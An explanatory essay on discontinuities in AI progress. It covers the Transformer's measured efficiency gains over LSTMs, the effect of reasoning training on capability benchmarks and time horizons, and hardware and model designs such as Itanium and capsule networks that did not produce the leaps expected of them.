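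Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

In the three-word example "river bank flooded", each query and key has four numbers, so √d is 2. The query for "bank" is (1, 0, 1, 2), and the first number in each value stands for water and the second for money.

| Word | Key | Query · key | Score | e^score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (0, 1, 2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
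| bank | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| flooded | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |

The new numbers for "bank" are 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.09 × (1, 0), or about (0.88, 0.12). They began evenly split between the word's two meanings and now mostly represent the one about water. In a real network the lists are longer (64 numbers in the 2017 design), their values are set by training, and a single number seldom has such a clear meaning.

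Dividing by √d keeps the scores small. With lists of 64 random numbers, a typical dot product is about 8, and e⁸ is nearly 3,000. Without the division, one word would take almost all the weight, and small changes to the scores would barely alter the result, so the gradients computed by backpropagation would be close to zero.

The full design repeats this calculation many times. Each attention layer runs eight sets of queries, keys and values side by side, so that different sets can pick up different relationships. A small ordinary network then processes each word separately. Self-attention ignores word order, so each word would get the same result in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Vaswani and his co-authors therefore added to each word a pattern of numbers that depends on its position.

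A network that learns by predicting the next word must not use later words to do so. The Transformer's decoder sets their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. In the example, "bank" would then draw only on "river" and itself, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

### Why the work runs in parallel

Within a layer, the calculation for "bank" does not need the results for "river" or "flooded", so a graphics processor can handle all three words at once with a few matrix multiplications. Layers still run one after another, but the 2017 network had six in its encoder and six in its decoder regardless of sentence length, while a recurrent network needs a step for every word.

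The decoder also trains in parallel, because the training data already contain the correct translation. The network can predict every word of it at once, while masking hides the later words from each prediction. A trained Transformer still writes new text one word at a time, because each word depends on the previous ones.

Self-attention also connects any two words in a single step. In a recurrent network, information from the first word of a fifty-word sentence goes through 49 updates before it reaches the last word, and some of it can be lost at each one.

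The drawback of self-attention is that it compares every word with every other. For n words, each represented by d numbers, a self-attention layer takes roughly n² × d operations and a recurrent layer n × d². In the 2017 design d was 512, so for a fifty-word sentence a self-attention layer takes about 1.3 million operations and a recurrent layer about 13 million. The two are equal at 512 words, and beyond that self-attention takes more operations.

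### Translation scores and training cost in 2017

Vaswani and colleagues tested the Transformer on translation from English into German and French. The base model trained for 12 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors, and the big model trained for 3.5 days.

| System | German score | French score | Training for German (10¹⁸ FLOP) | Training for French (10¹⁸ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
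| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 39.9 | 23 | 140 |
| Recurrent network with "experts" | 26.0 | 40.6 | 20 | 120 |
| Convolutional network | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 | 150 |
| Several convolutional networks combined | 26.4 | 41.3 | 77 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 | 23 |

The big model had the best scores in both languages. The base model scored higher than every competing model in German but had the lowest French score in the table.

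The Transformer's saving in training compute depended on the model it was compared with. For translation into German, the base Transformer used 23 times less than ensembles of networks, six or seven times less than single recurrent networks, and three times less than the single convolutional network. For French, the big Transformer used 52 times less than the ensembles and five to seven times less than any single network.

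*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses these results to put the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 20 to 50. That range is generous because it compares the Transformer with its rivals' combined networks, which took eight times as much compute to train as one network and improved the score by only about a point. The paper also describes the lower figure as a comparison on French, although the compute figure is for German and the base Transformer scored below its rivals on French. But the big Transformer scored higher than any rival, and a rival might have needed far more compute to match it.

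### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the Transformer's gain over the LSTM changes with scale, which a comparison at one scale cannot show. They trained both designs on the same web text, using Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate, the size of each weight adjustment, separately for each design, and then fitted a curve to each design's loss as compute increased.

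The loss above the floor fell as compute to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. From the ratio of the two exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its gain by about 2.4:

10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1) ≈ 2.4

The gain over the LSTM therefore depends on where one measures it:

| Point of comparison | Gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Easier target (loss 3.4 above the floor) | 7.9 times |
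| Stricter target (loss 2.5 above the floor) | 29 times |
| Compute typical of 2017 | about 77 times |
| Compute typical of 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) | 352 times |

The last two figures come from extending the fitted curves far beyond the experiments. The 2023 figure also assumes that developers followed OpenAI's 2020 recipe, which spent most of any extra compute on a larger network and little on more text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and his co-authors estimate that this correction, a change of recipe and not of architecture, gave a further gain of 3.7 times at 2023 compute. That gain also depends on scale, because the two recipes gave similar results at the scales OpenAI had tested.

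Most of the other changes tested saved much less. A newer activation function (the formula that sets a unit's output) gave a 1.17-fold saving, a newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44-fold, and a better optimiser (the rule for adjusting weights) gave 1.67-fold. Moving the step that keeps numbers in a stable range from after attention to before it gave a 1.87-fold saving, and simplifying that step gave 1.09-fold. Different learning rate schedules made less than 5% difference.

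These savings also overlapped. Undoing four of the changes one at a time suggested a combined gain of 3.55 times, but undoing all four together showed a gain of only 1.33 times. Gundlach and his co-authors compare undoing a single change to putting a Model T's engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T, so the test exaggerates how much the newer engine contributed. A Transformer without the four changes also improved with scale at almost the same rate, with an exponent of 0.089.

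The mixture-of-experts network, in which each token uses only part of the weights, is one of the smaller changes but may deserve more credit. Gundlach and co-authors took a twofold gain from earlier studies and treated it as constant. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two studies that found sevenfold and twentyfold gains, both growing with compute.

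### The 22,000-fold estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) measured progress by fitting a statistical model to existing results for about 230 language models published from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly five to fourteen. At that rate, compute efficiency would have improved about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023.

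Ho and his co-authors called this a naive extrapolation. No pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000. One of the researchers later wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the method wrongly assumed all laboratories had equally good software at any given date, so the true rate could be much slower.

Gundlach and his co-authors can account for a gain of 3,360 times by 2023, the product of 352 for the Transformer, 3.7 for the better recipe and 2.6 for the remaining changes. A further factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, the switch to the Transformer makes up 72% of the gain they can explain.

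The two studies disagree less than the totals suggest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, points out that a method based on dates records progress even in years when nobody invents anything, because the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute and developers use more compute each year. When Gundlach and his co-authors hold compute at 10¹⁶ FLOP, they find that the decade's improvements together may amount to a gain of only about 20 times.

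The same difference in method helps explain why Ho and colleagues credit the Transformer itself with a gain of only 7.2 (range 3.3 to 45.7). Their model treats the Transformer's advantage as nearly constant and attributes the rest to the yearly trend. At their rate, a gain of 7.2 represents about two years of progress and a gain of 77 about four and a half, both well short of the ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity. But the trend includes the Transformer's own contribution, so progress before 2017 was probably slower and the jump probably represents more years.

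### How far to trust the comparison

The figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. At six FLOP per weight per token, the largest LSTM in the experiments took at most about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The gain of 352 at 2023 compute is for an LSTM trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than ten million times as much. Even the figure of 29 probably requires a slight extrapolation, since the fitted curve implies that an LSTM needs several times 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach the stricter target.

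Small errors in the exponents grow quickly when the results are extrapolated that far. When Gundlach and his co-authors changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the estimated total gain changed from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860. An earlier version of their paper, which Forethought quotes, put the gain at 2017 compute at 91 instead of 77. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows within the tested range is much more reliable than any of the extrapolated multiples.

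The comparison used a single-layer LSTM, a reasonable choice because a two-layer version did worse at every size tested. But researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs. Better settings, or later LSTM variants that the experiment left out, could narrow the gap.

Neither study separates better data from better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained model designs from 2019 to 2025 on text datasets from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a gain of 12.0, and better designs and training recipes gave a gain of 3.7. They judged models by multiple-choice tests instead of loss, and doubt that careful data selection matters as much for large models. Their comparison starts with GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, so the small gain from design fits the finding that changes after 2017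 saved little. Better data could also explain some of the missing factor of 6.5.

A fourth limitation is that counting FLOP ignores how long the arithmetic takes, which understates the Transformer's importance. With equal compute on the same chips, an LSTM takes longer to train than a Transformer because it must process words one after another. Ho et al. acknowledge that their figure may be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use more compute. That was probably its main advantage in practice, but none of these studies measured it.

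### One step or several

Most of the Transformer's parts already existed. Attention was three years old, and researchers had used self-attention for reading comprehension and summarising, usually together with a recurrent network. The attention formula was new only in its division by √d. At least three earlier designs, including the convolutional network in the translation table, had tried other ways to avoid word-by-word calculation.

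The Transformer's new steps were to remove recurrence completely and to run several attention calculations side by side in each layer. It fits Henderson and Clark's definition of an architectural innovation well, because its designers kept familiar components and changed how those components worked together. It also resembles the turbo code, which Berrou and Glavieux assembled from existing parts.

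Adding attention in 2014 raised translation scores by nine points with the same data and training time, while the Transformer raised the best German score by two. Attention relaxed a limit on memory, and the benefit was visible immediately. The Transformer let developers use more compute, so most of its benefit appeared only once they did.

### Who saw its importance in 2017

Specialists quickly recognised that the Transformer was a good idea. A reviewer of the paper for NIPS 2017, where it was published, called the approach "quite strikingly different" and noted that it removed a bottleneck in training. Noam Shazeer, one of the paper's eight authors, later recalled in *Transformers*, a newspaper article about the team, that he expected self-attention to make life "much, much better for all AI researchers". He said this after the Transformer had become famous, so it is weak evidence of what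 he expected at the time.

*Attention Is All You Need* reported results on translation and on analysing the grammar of English sentences, and did not forecast anything like a general-purpose chatbot. According to Best of AI's *8 Google Employees Invented Modern AI. Here's the Inside Story*, a summary of a magazine article, people at Google at first saw the Transformer as one interesting project among others, and OpenAI was the first to build its products on it.

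The evidence available in 2017 could not show how large the gain would become. The published results implied a three- to sevenfold saving over single networks. A very small test might even have favored the old design, since Ho and his co-authors note that LSTMs can be more efficient than Transformers at small scale.

Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, the compute available would let even a badly built one beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers would notice. If so, the invention could have come several years later than it did, but probably not decades later.

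### From translation to ChatGPT

OpenAI trained its first GPT model, a Transformer that predicts the next word, in 2018. GPT-3 followed in 2020, three years after the Transformer and six years after attention. It had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, almost 14,000 times as much as the big translation model of 2017. Ho and his co-authors attribute 89% of the improvement from a 2016 LSTM to GPT-3 to more weights and data, and 11% to better algorithms. Their method does not account for the Transformer's role in making the increase in weights and data practical.

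ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022, almost five and a half years after the Transformer paper. Besides the Transformer, it needed post-training on human preferences, which made the model much better at following instructions. By March 2023, NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run such models, was calling it the most popular computer application in history (*AI Opener*, 2023).

If the 352-fold gain is roughly right, an LSTM would have needed at least 10²⁶ FLOP to match GPT-3. Developers first trained models with that much compute in the mid-2020s, and an LSTM would have taken much longer to train than a Transformer on the same chips.

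## Training language models to reason before answering, 2024

The Transformer let developers put more compute into training. OpenAI's o1, first released in September 2024, made it worthwhile to put more compute into each answer too. Before replying, o1 writes out its reasoning, often at great length. OpenAI trained it to do this by rewarding reasoning that ended in a correct answer. The network was still a Transformer. This was the first large jump in AI after companies had published safety frameworks and governments had set thresholds based on training compute, which this kind of progress barely increases.

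### Rewarding answers that a program can check

A language model runs its whole network once for each token it writes. The number of layers limits how many steps of calculation fit into one run, so a model that has to answer immediately cannot work through a long problem. Writing down the steps avoids this limit, because each new token passes through all the layers again and can draw on everything already written. The Transformer has no recurrence, but writing down the steps restores part of it by letting a calculation continue for as many steps as the problem needs.

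Reasoning training teaches a model to use those steps well. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from rewards, and it works best on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a numerical result or code that must pass tests. A typical version has four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, say 16. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
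2. A program gives a reward of 1 to each solution with the right final answer and 0 to the rest. It ignores the working.
3. The training program subtracts the average reward from each solution's reward.
4. Backpropagation adjusts the weights so that solutions with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

change in weights ∝ sum of (reward − average reward) × gradient of log(probability of the solution)

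If four of the 16 solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average gives each right solution a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need problems that it solves only some of the time.

Solutions that check a result or try a second approach are more likely to be correct, so training makes the model do both more often, without anyone having to show it how to reason.

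### From a prompt to a training method

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that a large model solved more problems when its prompt included a few examples with worked steps, which they called a chain of thought. On a set of school mathematics problems, their largest model's score rose from 18% to 57% with no extra training. The same year, Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford introduced STaR, a method that had a model write out reasoning for many questions, trained it on the reasoning that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. On a test of common sense, the model nearly matched one about 30 times its size.

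OpenAI published o1's scores but few details of its training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, along with its weights, and described the method. An experimental version, R1-Zero, started from a model that had only been pre-trained, and it learned mainly from rewards based on whether its answers were right. During training its score on the AIME, a hard American mathematics exam for high-school students, rose from about 16% to more than 70%, and its solutions grew longer on their own. The starting model may have had an advantage, since Epoch AI notes that it had learned partly from an earlier version of R1.

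The lead time was short compared with the earlier cases. OpenAI's o1 came less than three years after Wei's prompts, and a rival published a similar method four months later.

### Test scores, and a correction

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o, probably the model on which o1 was based, averaged 12% on the 2024 AIME. o1 scored 74% with one attempt at each question and 83% when it gave the most common answer from 64 attempts. In programming contests, the preview version of o1 did better than 62% of human competitors, while GPT-4o did better than 11%.

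In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, the successor to o1, had solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians. No earlier model had passed 2%. This became the best-known score of the period, but Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, got about 10% when it tested the public version of o3 in April 2025. OpenAI had used more run-time compute and an earlier set of problems, and the model it eventually sold was a different, cheaper one. OpenAI had also funded FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems. The public version's score was still about five times the earlier best.

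A reasoning model's score therefore means little without the cost of getting it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that much of the recent progress on advanced tests had depended on more expensive models, but that the price of reaching a given score was falling five- to tenfold a year.

### What the training was worth in compute

Epoch AI estimated how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1 by fitting a curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their pre-training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much as it used. Across several tests and models, this compute-equivalent gain ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of 10. Reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

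The gain comes with more computation at run time. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without long reasoning, which allowed Epoch AI to separate the effect of the training from that of the longer answers. Each accounted for about half the gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor with long reasoning off, and 10 to 20 times as many again with it on, for a total of roughly 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer.

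Epoch AI suggests that the gain was plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these tests. That is true if the Transformer's gain was 7.2 times, but not if it was 77. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts reasoning training among the changes that can't sensibly be expressed as efficiency gains. This objection is strongest for the largest estimates, since Epoch AI says there may not be enough text to pre-train the hypothetical model. If software progress is tenfold per year, a tenfold gain equals one year of progress.

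The benefit also varied by task. Reasoning models did no better on about a tenth of the tests that Epoch AI examined, and barely improved at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. On most of the other tests, they gained more than five percentage points.

### Putting 38 tests on one scale

Any single test is a poor instrument for spotting an acceleration, because weak models score close to zero on it and strong ones close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D:

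score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α sets how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce all the scores together. The estimated capability was 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.28 for o1. On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 4, they would score about 28% and 75%.

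Ho and colleagues then fitted a line with a single bend to the best models over time. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before the bend and by 0.69 after it, 1.95 times as fast. The bend fell in April 2024, five months before o1, so reasoning training cannot be the whole explanation unless the date is wrong. The date may well be wrong, or the bend may be noise. In simulations of progress with no acceleration, their method still reported one 38% of the time on average.

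The scale also measures the size of the jump. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored 1.81, the highest of the notable models they list from before September 2024. A small version of o1 reached 2.16 that September. The difference equals one year of progress at the older rate, or about nine months after subtracting the time between the two releases. At the faster rate, it is only three months. All of these figures are far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

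Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version of the measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By Epoch AI's count, the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The scale sets GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first at 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. That 16-point rise over about 13 months almost exactly matches the faster rate.

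### The length of tasks that models can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a different measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR estimates how long each of its tasks, mostly in software, takes a skilled person new to the project, and fits a curve to a model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures difficulty, not how long the model works.

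METR (2026) revised its estimates in January 2026, using 228 tasks:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Likely range (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 | 3 to 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

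The horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 on, but every 89 days from 2024 on. Much of the change in the table comes between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the horizon grew twelvefold in nine months. Some of this growth is probably an artefact. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the same tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The first reasoning models crossed the easier range.

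The flat stretch cannot explain the later growth. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, when horizons were all above 30 minutes, the horizon still doubled about every 3.7 months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied how the human times were handled, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

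METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the figures in minutes in the table.

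Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work looks nothing like this. Using internal data that OpenAI and Google published, Naam compared the length of tasks that models finish 80% of the time with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. METR itself would expect part of this gap, since its tasks are tidy and need no background knowledge. More important here, Naam found that the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart implied. Four months is a short record, but it suggests that the acceleration may be smaller outside the tests.

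### Who expected it

Noam Brown, who had built poker programs that search ahead before each bet, came close to predicting the change. When he joined OpenAI in July 2023, he wrote that a general version of this method might one day make language models a thousand times better, and that a thousandfold rise in running costs could be worth paying for a new cancer drug. He was expressing a hope and gave no date.

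Ho and colleagues found that a straight line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. After o1 appeared, some forecasters expected too much. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, as companies scaled up reinforcement learning. METR's figure for GPT-5 at the time was 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jumps.

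Others expected the faster pace to fade. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, argued that growth would return to its old rate in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning had been easy to scale only while it used a small share of companies' compute. METR's November update shows no slowdown yet.

### A step or a steeper slope

A one-off improvement raises a trend line and leaves its slope alone. A lasting change makes the line steeper from then on:

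step: progress = a + b × t, plus a fixed amount s after the change

change of slope: progress = a + b × t, plus c × (years since the change)

A one-time jump and a faster rate of progress look much the same for the first few months and then diverge. If Epoch AI's index had gained five points from o1 and then returned to 8 points a year, it would be five points above its old trend today. Instead, it has risen 15 points a year since April 2024. By September 2026 it was about 17 points above the old trend, equal to two years of progress at the old rate, and the gap was still growing.

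Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results from earlier ones. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on three of four measures, with a jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the result does not prove a sudden break. It also does not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because companies began using more run-time compute and more reinforcement learning in the same few months.

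More than two years after o1, a single step cannot explain the newer data on the index and the 50% horizon. An earlier reading of METR's data does look like a step. A commenter on the early 2026 essay pointed out that the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five, stagnated after GPT-4, rose sharply, and then returned to its earlier slope after o3, but above the old line.

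AI's own contribution to research may now be a second cause of the steeper slope. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, examined the company's internal data. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI's contribution is probably the main reason the fast pace continues. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up, and adds that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one step, at a 2026 model called Mythos, and no change of pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*,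 credits part of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for the same research effort. Reasoning training probably started the acceleration, but its share of the current pace is unknown.

The change of slope is also clearest where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML, gives models five attempts at writing code for unusual problems, with no outside tools. It shows no acceleration, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline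 above the bar" at designing evaluations, when every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

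## Designs that promised a leap and did not deliver one

Many designs looked as promising at first as turbo codes or the Transformer but achieved much less. Most of the computer industry expected Intel and Hewlett-Packard's Itanium processor to take over the market for powerful servers. Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped popularize backpropagation, thought his capsule networks might matter as much as his earlier work. State-space models such as Mamba offered a substitute for attention that needed less computation, but developers now mostly use the two together.

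### Itanium, 1989 to 2021

A processor can save time by carrying out several instructions at once, as long as none of them needs another's result. Take three instructions:

a = b + c

d = e × f

g = a + d

To compute (a + b) + (c × d), a processor can do the first addition and the multiplication together, but the final addition has to wait for both. Ordinary fast processors have circuits that check for such dependencies while the program runs. In 1989 HP researchers began looking for an alternative, because they expected these circuits to become too complex as processors ran more instructions at once.

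They moved the checking from the chip to the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. The compiler would pack instructions into bundles of three and mark which ones could run at the same time. The arithmetic units stayed much the same, but the division of work between chip and compiler changed, so this was an architectural change in Henderson and Clark's sense.

In 1993 HP set two of its teams to design competing chips, one conventional and one of the new kind. In simulation the new design was more than twice as fast. Intel joined the project in 1994 and dropped its plan for a 64-bit version of x86, the chip family in most personal computers, which would have let those chips use far more memory than 32-bit ones. Albert Yu, who ran Intel's processor business, told competitors, "If you think you have a future, you don't." Compaq and Silicon Graphics decided to stop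 developing their own processors and switch to the new chip, Itanium.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First chip | 1998 | 2001 |
| Speed | More than twice a conventional design, in simulation | No better than rival chips at launch |
| Servers | 70% of the 64-bit market in 2002 | 12% of Itanium and rival high-end (RISC) servers sold in 2007 |
| Personal computers | Eventually replaces other designs | Never entered the market |

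Itanium's 12% share was 55,000 servers out of 472,000, a total that excludes the 8.4 million x86 servers sold that year. Its share of revenue was higher because a typical system cost more than $200,000. In mid-2008 it took 26% of revenue in the market it shared with IBM's and Sun's high-end chips. But by then HP accounted for almost all Itanium sales, and it agreed to pay Intel about $690 million in two deals to keep making the chips. Intel shipped the last ones in 2021.

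The compiler was much harder to write than the designers had expected. A compiler runs before the program does, so it cannot know, for example, whether a number will be ready in the chip's fast memory or will take a long time to arrive. Itanium also ran existing x86 programs slowly, and few programs had been written for it at first. In 2003 AMD released the Opteron, which extended x86 to 64 bits and ran the old programs well. Intel copied the approach in its own x86 server chips a year later.

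Intel had warnings about Itanium. Its i860 chip of 1989 also relied on software to pair up instructions, and it failed because compilers never made much use of the feature. In 1997 an Intel engineer said publicly that the first Itanium would run x86 programs more slowly than the fastest x86 chips, which would go on improving at their usual rate. Critics pointed out in 1998 that a chip aimed only at expensive machines was vulnerable to cheaper chips moving into that market. Many others in the industry kept their doubts to themselves because they feared retaliation from Intel, so the agreement among forecasters was weaker evidence than it seemed.

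### Capsule networks, 2017

The shared weights of a convolutional network such as AlexNet let it recognise a feature anywhere in a picture, but they do not help when an object is tilted, stretched or photographed from a new angle. Developers can add detectors or training pictures for each kind of view, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of ways a view can vary. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) tried to avoid this exponential growth.

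A capsule is a small group of neurons whose outputs form a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. The arrow's length is the probability that a certain object, or part of one, is in the picture. Its direction describes properties such as position, size and angle. A formula keeps the length below 1:

output = (|s|² ÷ (1 + |s|²)) × (s ÷ |s|)

Here s is the capsule's total input and |s| is its length. An input of length 0.5 gives an output of length 0.2, and an input of length 3 gives 0.9.

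Each capsule also predicts the properties of every larger object it might belong to, and sends more of its output to the object on which other parts agree. Suppose that two parts could belong to object P or object Q:

| | Prediction for P | Prediction for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Part 2 | (2, 0) | (0, −2) |

The parts start by dividing their output equally between P and Q. P's input is then (2, 0), so its output has length 0.8. The predictions for Q cancel, so its output is zero. The network measures agreement by multiplying each prediction by the object's output, which gives 1.6 for P and 0 for Q. Softmax, also used in attention, turns these into new shares of 0.83 and 0.17. In the next round, the length of P's output rises to 0.92 and Q's stays at zero.

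The early results were good. On single handwritten digits, the capsule network got 0.25% wrong, against 0.39% for a convolutional network with about four times as many weights. On pairs of overlapping digits, it got 5.2% wrong, against 8.1%. On digits distorted in ways they had not been trained on, a capsule network got 79% right and a convolutional network 66%.

"History is going to repeat itself," Hinton told the *New York Times*, adding "I think", according to the University of Toronto's *With latest AI research, U of T's Geoffrey Hinton aims to improve* (2017). Sabour and colleagues wrote more cautiously in the paper that capsules would probably need many more small insights before they could beat a highly developed technology. They also reported a poor result on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, where seven capsule networks working together got 10.6% wrong.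 Convolutional networks had about the same error rate when researchers first tried them on it.

Capsule networks had still not caught up with other image classifiers by 2023. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues found that the best capsule network on record classified 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly on its first guess, compared with about 90% for the best convolutional networks and Transformers. Nobody had shown the original design working on ImageNet at all. Other researchers had reported that adding layers did not help and that the routing step did not improve accuracy.

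Mitterreiter and colleagues then trained 121 versions to find out why. The routing was supposed to change with the picture, so that a capsule for a wheel could feed a car in one photograph and a bicycle in another. In a typical network, capsules in the second and third layers had up to 16 possible targets but effectively used fewer than two. Many capsules also stopped working, and of the 16 in each layer, about 15 were active in the second and about six in the fourth. The cause was the same fading of corrections that had made early deep networks hard to train.

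Another explanation is that existing tools did not suit these designs. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, gave capsules as an example. Software for graphics processors relies on a small set of operations that engineers have tuned by hand, and capsules need different ones. The easiest way to run capsules was to build them from the tuned operations, which meant moving about a hundred times more data than necessary. One automatic tool found a program for a single capsule operation that was faster than a hand-tuned one, but the search took 17 minutes, and a whole network contains many operations.

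The evidence points mainly to a fault in the design. Slow software probably discouraged experiments that might have found a fix, but it does not explain why accuracy did not rise with more layers or why the routing hardly varied, since a slow program computes the same answer as a fast one.

### State-space models, 2021 to 2026

The cost of attention grows with the square of the length of the text. State-space models return to the older idea of a fixed-size state that the network updates at each word, but they use a simpler update than the LSTM does. With a state h of just one number and an input x, the update is:

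new h = a × old h + b × x

Applying it three times gives the third state directly from the inputs:

h₃ = a²b × x₁ + ab × x₂ + b × x₃

If each state is a times the previous state plus b times the current input, with a = 0.5, b = 1 and a starting state of 0, then the inputs 4, 2 and 6 give states of 4, 4 and 8. The third state can also be computed directly from the inputs, as 1 + 1 + 6 = 8. Because the network does not need the second state to find the third, a graphics processor can train on all the words at once, which the LSTM's update does not allow.

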